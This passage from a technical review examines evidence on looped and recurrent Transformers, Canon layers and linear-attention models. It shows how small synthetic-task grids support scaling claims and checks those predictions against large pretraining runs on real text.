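On the longer 32-node cycle, the ordinary model never got past one hop in three runs. The looped model reached six hops in one run, one hop in another, and none in the third. Allen-Zhu's Transformers with Canon layers answered 16-hop questions with no more than 12 layers and no loops, so looping is not the only way to make deep chains learnable. Sesodia and colleagues did not test looping and Canon layers together.

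They probed the models' internal vectors to find the first layer at which each intermediate node could be read off, and the results show that the loop follows the chain. With 16 loops for eight hops, most of the models they examined moved about one node per loop and then stopped. With only four loops, these models fitted several hops into each loop. In the ordinary 32-layer model on four-hop questions, the intermediate nodes generally became readable only from about layer 25 onwards.

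A second test confirmed that the looped model uses these nodes. While the model was partway through one question, Sesodia and colleagues copied in the internal state from another question with a different start node. The model then finished the other question's walk and gave that question's answer.

### Running more loops than in training

A looped model can repeat its layers more times than it did in training, so it might answer deeper questions without further training. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using facts that the model had to recall from its weights. They invented 200 entities and ten relations, and added longer chains of facts to the training data only after a model reached 95% accuracy on shorter ones.

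A four-layer model learned chains of two or three hops when its layers were applied once, 13 hops with six loops, and 16 hops with eight. Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers also learned longer chains than the four-layer model without looping, but not as long as looped models of the same depth.

Kohli and colleagues then trained several looped models on chains of up to 12 hops and tested them on longer ones. With extra loops at test time, the model trained with six loops could handle chains of up to 14 hops, and the model trained with eight loops could handle up to 19. The ordinary models didn't generalise beyond the hop counts they had trained on.

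Too many loops reverse the gain. With more loops, the right answer's score relative to its nearest competitor rises, peaks and then falls, an effect researchers call overthinking. Varying the number of loops during training slowed this decline. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation, in which the learned update that carries information further with each loop also determines when more loops start to do harm.

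Ouro, a looped model trained on text, became less accurate when run with more loops than it was trained with. The 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version, trained with four loops, scored 76% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when run with four loops and 39% when run with eight.

A shortcut in an earlier version of Kohli and colleagues' dataset had produced much better results, making models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seem able to answer 80-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues swapped the models' internal vectors between questions and found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. Because the relations were random, a relation could link different entities to the same entity, so after many hops the starting point hardly mattered. They removed the shortcut by making every relation a permutation, which never links two entities to the same one. Depo's cycles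 have the same property.

### Combining facts that never appeared together

Looping may also help when facts are stored in the weights. An ordinary Transformer that has learned a fact in its lower layers can't use it for a second hop in its upper layers unless it learns the fact again there. A looped model applies the same weights on every pass, so it could use the fact for a later hop without learning it twice.

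Kohli and colleagues tested this by training models on every fact individually but leaving 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training questions. An ordinary eight-layer model never learned to combine these facts, but a four-layer model looped twice did after thousands of passes through the data. In Depo, by contrast, the links are in the prompt, where every layer can look them up. This may be why a lower learning rate was enough for the ordinary model there.

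Looping was less reliable in other experiments. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a model that looped twice learned to answer two-hop questions, but its accuracy on facts it had never combined in training was far from perfect because of how it represented the intermediate entity between loops. Adjusting the vector for that entity, without further training, nearly closed the gap. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the upper half of each model shared the weights of the lower half. The four-layer version trained unstably and scored only about 10% on the hardest two-hop test, while deeper versions did better.

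### Looped language models

Much of what a model needs for ordinary text is stored knowledge, so looping should help less there. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens and compared 12 layers looped twice with a model of about a billion parameters that had 24 separate layers.

| Measure | 12 layers, applied once | 12 layers, 2 loops | 24 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.16 | 7.90 | 7.40 |
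| Questions answered from memory | 8.2% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Variable puzzles | 35.7% | 51.2% | 47.5% |

The puzzles are short chains such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". The 3.7-point lead on them is not conclusive by itself, because another small training change in the same paper moved the score by 5 points. But blocks of 8, 6 and 4 layers, looped to the same total depth, all scored above 55%. Looping therefore appears to improve puzzle scores, even though these looped models predicted text less well.

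Zhu and colleagues found a similar disadvantage on general benchmarks. They trained models of several sizes on 20 billion tokens, and the ordinary model had a higher average score than the looped model of equal depth in every comparison. At the largest size, the gap was 1.7 points with two loops and 2.5 points with four.

They nevertheless trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, because looping improves what a model can do with a fixed number of parameters. Training began with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they reduced the number to four. The 1.4-billion-parameter model roughly matched Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters. Ouro scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (78.9% against 72.9%), and lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.4% against 73.2%).

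Zhu and colleagues attribute Ouro's strength to better use of knowledge, as on Mano, and support this with MMLU scores by subject. Between the first loop and the fourth, accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics but only from 36% to 39% in global facts. Other subjects fit this explanation less well, such as high-school geography, which is mostly factual but rose from 44% to 82%. Ouro was also trained to use four loops, so comparing its scores after one loop and after four can't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning.

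### Recurrence along the text

*The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) adds depth in another way. In a standard layer, the key and value at each position are computed from the layer's input at that position. In this design, later positions use a key and value computed from the layer's output instead, so they can use what earlier positions have already retrieved in the same layer.

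This allows one layer to do associative recall. In the sequence A 4 … A, the position of 4 can attend to the A before it and include that A in its own key, which the second A's query can then match. Oncescu and colleagues compared one recurrent layer with one standard layer on copying and on the tasks in MAD, the suite from which Tasklets took several of its tasks. The recurrent layer was far more accurate on every task except compression, where neither layer reproduced whole sequences.

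A single standard layer is a weak baseline, however, because it is known to fail at recall, which a short convolution can fix. None of these tasks requires a long chain of hops either. When Depo's links are shuffled, a position could still build only on links earlier in the list.

The Recurrent Transformer also did better on real text. With 300 million parameters, a six-layer version reached a loss of 2.860, against 2.892 for the best standard model, which had 24 layers. But during training, each of its layers has to process the positions one after another, while a standard Transformer processes them in parallel. Two models with the same number of layers and parameters can therefore take very different amounts of time to train.

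### Matching parameters, depth or computation

If memory for the weights is the constraint, as on a phone, it makes sense to compare models with the same number of parameters, and looped models clearly do better. Storing keys and values from all four of Ouro's loops would take four times as much memory as storing them from one, but Zhu and colleagues found that the model could keep only those from the last loop while generating an answer, with almost no loss on GSM8K.

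If the computation needed for each answer matters most, it is better to compare models that use equal computation. Ouro's smaller model runs its 1.4 billion parameters four times, so it uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters. That is more than the 4-billion-parameter model with roughly equal performance uses.

Comparing designs at equal depth is the best way to test whether shared weights make a skill easier to learn, but only if each design is trained at its own best learning rate. Without that tuning, Sesodia and colleagues' result would have been five successes to none instead of five to four.

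One can also match both parameters and training computation by training the shallow model for longer. Kohli and colleagues plotted accuracy on two-hop questions against hours of training. Their four-layer model never learned the task without loops, and it learned in fewer hours with four loops than with two, although each training step took longer.

For text, the closest available comparison is between Ouro's smaller model and Qwen3 1.7B. Counting every loop, training the Ouro model took about as much computation as training an ordinary model of its size on 43 trillion tokens. Qwen3 1.7B is slightly larger and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the two used nearly equal computation. The Ouro model scored higher on all 12 benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues report for both. But the two models were trained on different text, and Ouro's later training included a large share of mathematics,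 code and worked answers, so the lead can't be credited to looping alone.

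## How are conclusions about scaling drawn from small models?

The largest multi-step reasoning models in Part 4.1 have about 85 million parameters, but the paper draws conclusions about designs that companies train at a hundred times that size. To support these conclusions, Allen-Zhu trained every architecture at several sizes on several versions of each task and looked for differences between architectures that held across all sizes and versions.

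### Three task sizes by four model sizes

The models have 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768, which makes four sizes. At each size, a separate model trains on each of three versions of the task. For Brevo1, the versions have at most 70, 90 or 110 nodes. This gives a grid of twelve accuracies per architecture, which Allen-Zhu calls a mini scaling law.

The grid is a scaling law only in a loose sense, because it has no fitted curve and covers a narrow range of sizes. Researchers usually derive a scaling law by fitting a curve to the losses of many models, often over a hundredfold range of sizes, and use it to predict the loss of a larger one. The grid's models have about 25 to 85 million parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables, a 3.4-fold range. The largest Brevo1 graphs have 1.6 times as many nodes as the smallest.

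For a given task size, every model trains for the same number of steps on the same problems in the same order. Models train for more steps on larger problems. On Brevo1, training lasts 100,000 steps for 70 nodes, 125,000 for 90 and 150,000 for 110. The problems get longer at about the same rate, so the number of problems a model trains on hardly changes. On Depo1, the steps rise by only 29% while the longest list grows by two thirds, so lower accuracy on the longest lists reflects both harder problems and somewhat fewer training problems.

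Each accuracy is the best of several runs. Depo and Brevo use four runs, one for each of four learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). Mano uses eight, with two random seeds at each of four learning rates. A full grid for one architecture takes 48 runs on Depo1 and 96 on Mano.

### Why a single cell can mislead

Even with eight runs per cell, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on Mano. Allen-Zhu attributes this to chance, which affects when a model progresses from short problems to longer ones. A model that would have progressed with slightly more training scores about the same as one that never could.

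In the Brevo1 results, on queries whose dependencies go five levels deep, the smallest plain RoPE Transformer scored 42% on graphs of 70 nodes and 48% on graphs of 90, although the larger graphs are harder. A wider model with the same eight layers scored only 24% with 90 nodes. Canon layers raised the smallest model's score on these queries by 38 points with 70 nodes, 2 with 90 and 8 with 110. An experiment at only one graph size could therefore have suggested either a large benefit from Canon layers or almost none.

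Comparing two designs in twelve cells makes it easier to spot a win that is due to luck. If the designs were equally good and the cells were independent, the new one would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all twelve. The real chance is higher because the cells share a training recipe and much of their randomness, but a large difference in the same direction in every cell is still unlikely to be luck.

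Reporting the best run means the grid measures what a design can reach with some tuning, not how reliably it gets there. A design that learns a task in 30% of its runs will succeed at least once in four runs 76% of the time, and at least once in eight runs 94% of the time.

### From accuracies to "30% more breadth"

Researchers turn a grid into a claim about breadth by taking the old design's accuracy on a small task and finding the larger task on which the new design matches it. The table gives the share of Brevo1 answers that were completely correct, first with 70 nodes and then with 110. The last column appears to be for Canon layers with RoPE on only a quarter of the dimensions, the combination Allen-Zhu found best overall.

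| Layers × width | Plain RoPE | Canon layers, full RoPE | Canon layers, quarter RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 512 | 42%, 12% | 84%, 26% | 94%, 68% |
| 8 × 768 | 64%, 10% | 88%, 45% | 95%, 79% |
| 12 × 512 | 89%, 40% | 90%, 54% | 95%, 80% |
| 12 × 768 | 92%, 53% | 92%, 65% | 97%, 88% |

Without Canon layers, the model with eight layers and a width of 768 scores 64% on graphs of 70 nodes. With them, it scores 88% at 70 nodes and 45% at 110. Linear interpolation between those two scores gives 64% at about 92 nodes, so the model with Canon layers handles roughly 30% more breadth at the same accuracy.

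The same calculation gives very different results at other sizes. For the 12-layer models, the calculation also uses the scores at 90 nodes, which were 75% and 81% with full RoPE and 90% and 94% with a quarter of it.

| Layers × width | Accuracy to match | Nodes with full RoPE | Nodes with quarter RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 512 | 42% | 99 (+41%) | over 110 |
| 8 × 768 | 64% | 92 (+32%) | over 110 |
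| 12 × 512 | 89% | 71 (+2%) | 92 (+31%) |
| 12 × 768 | 92% | 70 (none) | 97 (+38%) |

Adding only Canon layers to the 12-layer models gives almost no gain by this measure, mainly because they already did well at 70 nodes. The gain reappears on harder graphs. The largest model with Canon layers scores 65% at 110 nodes, and the plain version reaches that score at about 101 nodes, a gain of about 9%. The 30% figure better describes the 8-layer models, or the 12-layer models when they also use less RoPE. Allen-Zhu also based it on Brevo2, where the nearest step up, from 30 nodes to 40, is an increase of a third.

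The number of layers matters more here than the number of parameters. The plain model with 12 layers and a width of 512 has about 38 million parameters and scores 89% at 70 nodes. The one with 8 layers and a width of 768 has about 57 million and scores 64%. Canon layers raise the second model's score to 88%, so on these graphs they help about as much as four extra layers. Canon layers probably help most on problems near the limit of what a model can learn in the time available, and larger models can probably learn harder problems in that time. A 32-layer model therefore may not gain 30% on the same task.

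This method can't refine the claim of two to four times more reasoning depth, because Depo's three sizes vary the list length, not the number of hops. With scores only at the maximum hop count and at half of it, measured differences in depth tend to be factors of two, even if the true ratio is 1.5 or 3.

### Learning speed at a fixed budget

All architectures are trained for the same number of steps, so Allen-Zhu interprets differences in their scores as differences in how fast they acquire a skill, not in what they could eventually do. The effect of the stopping point is clearest in knowledge storage. The linear models' 40% lead on Capo comes from runs in which each fact appeared 100 times, but differences between architectures largely disappear after 1,000 appearances.

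A simple model of learning produces the same pattern. Suppose two designs can both eventually store 2 bits per parameter, and after n appearances of each fact a design has stored 2(1 − e^(−n/τ)) bits per parameter, where a larger τ means slower learning. With τ = 100 for one and 150 for the other, they have stored 1.26 and 0.97 bits per parameter after 100 appearances, a lead of 30% for the first. After 1,000 appearances, its lead is about 0.1%. These values of τ are made up, but they show how a large gap at one training budget can nearly disappear at a larger one.

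The gap at 100 appearances still has practical value because Allen-Zhu chose that number to imitate rare knowledge, and many facts appear only rarely in a language model's training text. The 40% lead is a prediction about those facts, and a model with that lead might have no advantage on facts that appear thousands of times.

Capo also supports claims about size better than the other tasks do, because its results in bits per parameter come from models with 1 to 500 million parameters. The grids for the other tasks don't cover a comparable range of sizes.

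On the reasoning tasks, a fixed stopping point can exaggerate a difference in learning speed. Suppose one design learns eight hops at step 90,000 and another at step 120,000. If both runs stop at step 100,000, the first design would score near 100% and the second near zero, although the second needs only a third more training. It would be fairer to compare the number of steps each design needs to reach, say, 90% accuracy. This would also make clear that the ratio is unknown for designs that never reached that accuracy.

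### MAD: testing small-task scores against text

A second approach is to check whether small-task scores predict results on text. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* with MAD, a suite of six tasks: recall of key-value pairs, recall with distracting tokens, recall of keys and values that span several tokens, selective copying, memorising a fixed table, and compression. In the compression task, the model must encode a random sequence in the vector at one position, and a small network reconstructs the sequence from that vector.

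They tested 21 architectures, each with two blocks and a width of 128. Starting from a basic version of each task, they made it harder in one respect at a time, with longer sequences, a larger vocabulary, more noise or fewer training examples (as few as 800). They then averaged each architecture's accuracy over all the versions. Every architecture with a fixed-size memory could store 4,096 numbers, so none had the advantage of a larger memory. For each setting, they tried three learning rates with two strengths of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and kept the best of the six runs.

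Poli and colleagues then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on The Pile, a large text collection. For a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, they trained models of several sizes (the smaller ones on more text) and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest perplexity. The perplexity at that size, called compute-optimal perplexity, is the best a design can achieve with that budget. Comparing designs on this measure evaluates each at its own best model size, which a comparison at equal parameter counts doesn't do.

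The main test compared successively improved versions of Hyena, a design based on gated convolutions. The changes included splitting the convolutions into heads, alternating them with attention layers and adding mixtures of experts. Versions with higher MAD scores had lower compute-optimal perplexity at every budget, and the relationship was close to linear. Scores from small models trained for minutes therefore ranked the versions in nearly the same order as training runs on text that used much more compute.

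It is less clear how far this carries over to other designs. The versions of Hyena each build on the last, which makes them easier to rank with a suite than unrelated designs. The repeat of the test with Mamba compared only two versions, so it could confirm the direction but not a correlation. It used compute budgets of up to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a fortieth of an academic-scale run. Poli and colleagues found that the correlation still existed across different families of architecture but was noisier. Part 4.1 is mainly about one such cross-family comparison, between Transformers and linear models.

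When the language models read text byte by byte instead of in the usual tokens, Transformers did clearly worse than Hyena and Mamba. Poli and colleagues concluded that rankings vary with the domain and the way text is split into tokens. A fixed set of puzzles that gives each design a single score can't predict rankings that change in this way. One of the six tasks, memorisation, also had no association with perplexity, probably because almost every design did equally well on it.

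MAD's tasks are also meant to predict perplexity, while Allen-Zhu's are meant to predict skills such as multi-step reasoning. Rare skills barely affect perplexity, so a task that correlates with perplexity may still be a poor guide to multi-step reasoning, and a task could be an excellent guide to reasoning without that correlation. MAD's two-block models are also too shallow for long chains of reasoning, and Poli and colleagues list extrapolating from such models to deep ones as a limitation.

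Zuhri and colleagues reused several MAD tasks in Tasklets but didn't compare the scores with those of models trained on text, so their results aren't evidence for or against the correlation.

*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) shows why averaging over several tasks is safer than relying on one. The paper used recall to decide how to arrange attention and state-space layers. With two-token keys and one-token values, one arrangement performed best. With one-token keys and two-token values, a different one did, and the better hybrids had more attention layers than in the first version. Even so, both versions favoured hybrids with few attention layers.

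### How the learning rate can change a ranking

In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that some published differences between architectures come from differences in tuning. They trained more than 3,000 models on recall and copying, with three seeds for each recall setting. Two-layer attention models solved the recall task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most learning rates and close to their best only in a narrow range. The learning rates tried in earlier work could miss that range.

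When Okpekpe and Orvieto tried more closely spaced learning rates, the recurrent models generally improved, Mamba most of all. Mamba could now solve recall on texts much longer than its width, although earlier results had suggested it couldn't. But Hyena still fell well short of attention when the models were narrow.

The way researchers match model sizes can matter as much. The copying results were:

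| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

A researcher who increased Mamba's parameter count to match the Transformer's would conclude that Mamba can't copy if they added layers, but would find no difference between the two models if they made Mamba wider.

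Part 4.1 avoids the cruder forms of both problems. It matches parameters layer by layer, so models in the same cell have the same depth and width, and each grid covers two widths. On Depo, Allen-Zhu trains every architecture at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002. Neighbouring rates differ by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten in Tasklets, so this search would miss a band of good rates inside its range only if the band were quite narrow.

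It is harder to rule out that some learning rates below 0.0003, the lowest tried on Depo, would work well. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* reports good results on its recall task at rates from 0.0001 to 0.001, and nearly half of that range, on a logarithmic scale, lies below 0.0003. Its models and task are different, so the range may not apply to Depo. But Allen-Zhu did try 0.0001 on Mano, and the runs on real text included an extra, lower rate for the linear models that was not used for the Transformers. If the linear models did best on Depo at 0.0003, lower rates would be worth testing.

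Some evidence suggests that tuning is not the main reason for the linear models' shallow reasoning. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that DeltaNet tolerates different learning rates about as well as a Transformer, and much better than Mamba or Mamba2. GDN uses the same correcting update as DeltaNet, yet it reasoned no deeper on Depo than Mamba2. This evidence is weaker because GDN also lets its memory fade, and Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that fading is what makes Mamba hard to train.

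Sensitivity to the learning rate may also depend on the software and training setup. In the sweeps reported by *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, pure state-space models performed well across a wide range of learning rates, and some hybrids made up mostly of state-space layers had the narrow range instead. The ranking of the architectures stayed mostly the same as long as each used a rate from the good range.

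Part 4.1's tuning therefore partly answers the objection. Tuning is unlikely to explain a contrast as large as 16 hops against four in three different linear models, although a few runs at lower learning rates would settle the question. Four learning rates and a single seed are not enough to establish small differences, such as GDN's slight lead on Brevo.

### What a three-by-four grid can support

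A grid of this kind is good evidence of which design is better when the difference is large. If one design beats another in all twelve cells, and by a wide margin in most, it probably also learns that skill faster at nearby sizes, given similar data and training.

The grid can also give a first hint of whether an advantage grows or shrinks with scale. Results on Brevo1 suggest that Canon layers help less as models get deeper but more as graphs get larger. These effects oppose each other when a larger model is given harder problems, and the grid doesn't determine the net effect. Predicting it would require testing several more model sizes and finding the largest graph on which each reaches a fixed accuracy.

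The evidence doesn't support numerical predictions for much larger models, so the figure of 30% more breadth should be applied only to the models that produced it. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 94 times as large as the largest model in the grid. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is almost four times as wide as the whole range the grid covers. A trend could curve too slightly to notice within the grid and still reverse a ranking by 8 billion parameters. Earlier comparisons on real text found rankings that changed over much smaller increases in scale.

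The grid also can't show how the designs would compare after ten times as much training, on texts of 100,000 tokens, or when one model has to learn all five skills together, because it doesn't vary the amount of training, the text length or the number of skills per model.

Extrapolating from puzzles to web text is a different kind of extrapolation, and adding more cells wouldn't justify it. Web text may contain too few hard problems for a faster learner to gain anything, in which case a real difference between architectures won't show up until the data improves or the training run gets longer. In the larger runs of Part 4.2, the results for Canon layers did go in the direction Allen-Zhu predicted in every matched pair of Transformers. Those runs used a better text collection and at least ten times as many tokens as the academic-scale runs, and Allen-Zhu couldn't tell which of the two changes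 made the difference visible.

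## Did the predictions hold in large-scale pretraining on real text?

Most of the predictions that could be tested on real text were right, at least in direction. Transformers improved with Canon layers, GLA nearly caught up with GDN once both had them, and linear models were worse at retrieving facts from their input. The biggest gap on the synthetic tasks was in reasoning depth, which remains untested on real text because almost none of the models learned even two-hop reasoning.

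The main evidence comes from the 64 pretraining runs in Part 4.2. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, and some of the smallest on two trillion. Sixteen runs compare a plain RoPE Transformer, modelled on Meta's Llama, with LlamaCanon, which has Canon layers at all four insertion points. The other 48 compare GLA, GDN and Mamba2 with and without extra Canon layers. Together, the runs took about 1.2 million GPU-hours.

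### Controls on data, tuning and memory

All 64 models trained on the same high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, because the choice of text can easily affect scores more than a change of architecture. Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models, each on a trillion tokens from one of three collections, and their average scores on ten benchmarks ranged from 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu to 60.1 with Nemotron-CC. On the same benchmarks, the Canon version of the 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored only about 1 point more than the plain one.

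A new design can also look better because the old one got less tuning. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates, then ran every model at its best two or three. The plain 8-billion-parameter Transformer was a strong baseline for Canon layers. It scored 62.6 on Nvidia's ten benchmarks, 2.5 points more than Nvidia's own Transformer of the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

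Published linear models differ in memory size and layer structure as well as in their update rules. With standard settings and a width *d* of 2,048, a GLA block stores 256*d* numbers in its recurrent memory, a GDN block stores 384*d*, and the two Mamba2 layers that correspond to one block together store 512*d*. Allen-Zhu gave all three 256*d*, which cut GDN's memory by a third and Mamba2's by half, and used the same division of parameters between the recurrent layer and the MLP. Allen-Zhu also replaced every second Mamba2 layer with an MLP, which standard Mamba2 doesn't have. The runs therefore compare update rules at equal memory, and a low score for this Mamba2 doesn't show that the published design is worse.

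GLA and GDN, however, have improved versions, which Allen-Zhu calls GLA5 and GDN2. Both designs have an output gate, which rescales each coordinate of the recurrent layer's output by an amount that depends on the layer's input. A full matrix for this gate takes 2*d*² weights, a third of the recurrent layer's weights. GLA5 and GDN2 replace it with two thin matrices, one that reduces the input to 16 numbers and one that expands those to the width of the output. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this cuts the gates from 1.07 billion weights to 6.55 million, and the saved weights go to the rest of the recurrent layer.

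Allen-Zhu expected a small gate to be enough. The reasoning was that training would struggle to coordinate a layer's input with the result of a long recurrent computation, so the gate would learn only simple adjustments. According to Part 4.2, the change helped first on the synthetic tasks and then in partial runs at 1 to 3 billion parameters. The paper includes neither set of runs, so outsiders can't check this prediction from the published results.

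### Canon layers in Transformers

The table shows average scores on 13 knowledge and common-sense benchmarks after training on a trillion tokens, without and with Canon layers. The linear models have their built-in short convolution in both cases. The average uses each benchmark's score at the learning rate that worked best for that benchmark.

| Model | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
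| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

Canon layers added 0.8 to 1.5 points to the Transformers' average and 1.3 to 2.9 points on MMLU, including in the runs on two trillion tokens. In all four combinations of size and token budget, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them.

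These gains are probably too large to be due to chance. In Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs, a similar average had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the noise is about the same here, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, and the smallest gain is nearly three times that.

In Part 4.2, the plain Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 57.7 after one trillion tokens and again after two trillion, so doubling the data didn't improve its score on this measure. That makes it less impressive that LlamaCanon, at the same size, scored higher after one trillion tokens (58.9) than the plain Transformer did after two trillion. The two budgets also used different batch sizes and learning rates, and Allen-Zhu treats the comparison as illustrative.

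The MMLU curves during training give the better estimate of savings. At 8 billion parameters, LlamaCanon reached the plain model's final accuracy after about 72% of the tokens, a saving of 28%. The savings were 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion. MMLU scores vary by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next, so Allen-Zhu recalculated the savings with smoothed curves and with targets a point higher or lower. The estimate stayed between 25% and 34% at 8 billion parameters but ranged from 21% to 46% at 1.3 billion. If Canon layers lengthen each step by 2% to 3%, as in a separate test with improved code, the saving in training time at 8 billion parameters is about a quarter.

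That estimate may be slightly low. The learning rate falls gradually to 1% of its peak over a run, and models usually improve as it falls. LlamaCanon reached the target while its learning rate was still nearly a fifth of the peak, so it would probably have scored higher if its schedule had ended at that point.

The cause of the gain is less clear, because LlamaCanon differs from the plain Transformer in two ways: it has Canon layers, and it applies RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. On Brevo, the 12-layer models improved much more with both changes than with Canon layers alone. GLA5's improvement is partial evidence that Canon layers help on their own, since the linear models have no position encoding to reduce. Training 1.3-billion-parameter Transformers with each change alone would separate the effects. With two learning rates for each, this would take about 28,000 GPU-hours,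 or 2% of what the 64 runs used.

### GLA5, GDN2 and Mamba2

Allen-Zhu predicted from the synthetic tasks that GLA with Canon layers would match GDN and beat Mamba2. In the table above, GDN2 leads GLA5 at every size without Canon layers, and they differ by at most 0.3 points when both have them.

The change is clear at 1.3 billion parameters, where GDN2 went from 1.1 points ahead to 0.3 behind. At 8 billion parameters, its lead only shrank from 0.4 to 0.2, which could be noise. The training loss is better evidence at that size. GLA5's loss stayed above GDN2's without Canon layers, but with Canon layers the two curves nearly coincided. Allen-Zhu also points out that the curves have the same small rises and falls, but this is less informative because both models trained on the same batches in the same order, and harder batches would raise both losses.

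"Matches" is also slightly too strong for MMLU. When both models had Canon layers, GDN2 led GLA5 by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and by 1.0 at 8 billion. The lead at 8 billion is more than half of the 1.8 points that the Transformer of that size gained with Canon layers.

GLA5 with Canon layers beat Mamba2 with Canon layers at every size, as predicted. However, GLA5 was already ahead at 3 and 8 billion parameters with only the built-in convolutions. At the smallest size, it led only with the extra Canon layers.

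Allen-Zhu also predicted that, among linear models, Canon layers would help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2. Training loss fell most for GLA5 and least for Mamba2 in all eight combinations of size and learning rate. Gains in the benchmark average followed the predicted order at 1.3 and 8 billion parameters but not at 3 billion. There, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points, as much as GLA5 and more than twice as much as GDN2.

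It is also unclear whether this order was a firm prediction. Part 4.2 lists it as a finding from the synthetic tasks, but in the summary of Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu wrote that GDN "benefits least". Someone who read only that summary would have expected GDN, not Mamba2, to come last. The two statements may refer to different baselines, one with the built-in convolution and one without it.

GLA5's benefit shrank as the models grew, from 2.8 points to 1.2 to 0.4. The share of tokens it saved on MMLU also fell, from 62% to 40% to 24%. If this continues, adding Canon layers to a linear model that already has a convolution may help little at the sizes companies train. The Transformers' savings showed no such decline.

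One result directly contradicts Allen-Zhu's claim in Part 4.1 that the residual design of Canon layers "never hurts performance". At 1.3 billion parameters, adding them to Mamba2 lowered its MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1, and the model stayed 2 to 3 points behind throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression. The drop was hard to see in the 13-benchmark average, because losing 2.3 points on one benchmark lowers that average by less than 0.2 points. Adding Canon layers raised Mamba2's MMLU score by 2.2 points at 3 billion parameters and didn't change it at 8 billion.

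### Recalling a birth year from the input

The clearest confirmation was for recall. In the one-hop birth-year test, Allen-Zhu varied the amount of Wikipedia text between the five stated birth years. The question is always about the first person, so a model can't answer correctly by copying the nearest year. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time.

| Background text | Transformers, 8 billion | Linear models, 8 billion |
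|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 tokens | At least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

The linear models could do the task, since they were nearly perfect without background text. They also had some advantages in training. At every size they took two to three times as many optimiser steps as the Transformers, and at the two smaller sizes they trained on texts of 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for the Transformers. Yet at 1.3 billion parameters, their accuracy fell as low as 72.5% with only 500 tokens of background text.

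GDN's correcting update, which should help with recall, gave no consistent benefit. With 2,000 tokens of background and Canon layers in both models, GDN2 scored 47.9%, 54.9% and 68.2% from the smallest size to the largest, and GLA5 scored 48.3%, 71.4% and 66.6%. GLA5 did worse at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion, perhaps because the larger model trained on texts only a third as long. Because of this difference in text length, these runs can't show how quickly recall improves with size alone.

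Standard benchmarks alone would not have revealed the gap. At one learning rate, the 8-billion-parameter GDN2 with Canon layers averaged 67.9 across 13 benchmarks, compared with 67.1 for LlamaCanon. But with 2,000 tokens of background, the GDN2 model recalled the birth year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for LlamaCanon.

The choice of recall test matters too. One popular test uses a sentence about a "special magic number" that stands out from the surrounding text. All 24 designs scored at least 99.4% on it with 500 tokens of text, and two 8-billion-parameter linear models scored 100% on one version with 8,000 tokens. The birth-year result also held in tests with cities, college names and full birth dates, and in an existing suite of questions about supplied passages, where even the plain Transformers beat every linear model of their size. This makes it less likely that the birth-year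 test, which Allen-Zhu designed, just happens to suit Transformers.

Allen-Zhu notes that independent work by Waleffe and colleagues in 2024 had a similar result. Their 8-billion-parameter Mamba2, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, was poor at looking up entries in a phone book. The recall ranking is therefore well supported, but it was a fairly safe prediction, because Arora and colleagues had linked weak recall to attention-free designs in 2023 and the academic-scale runs in Part 4.1 had already shown the gap.

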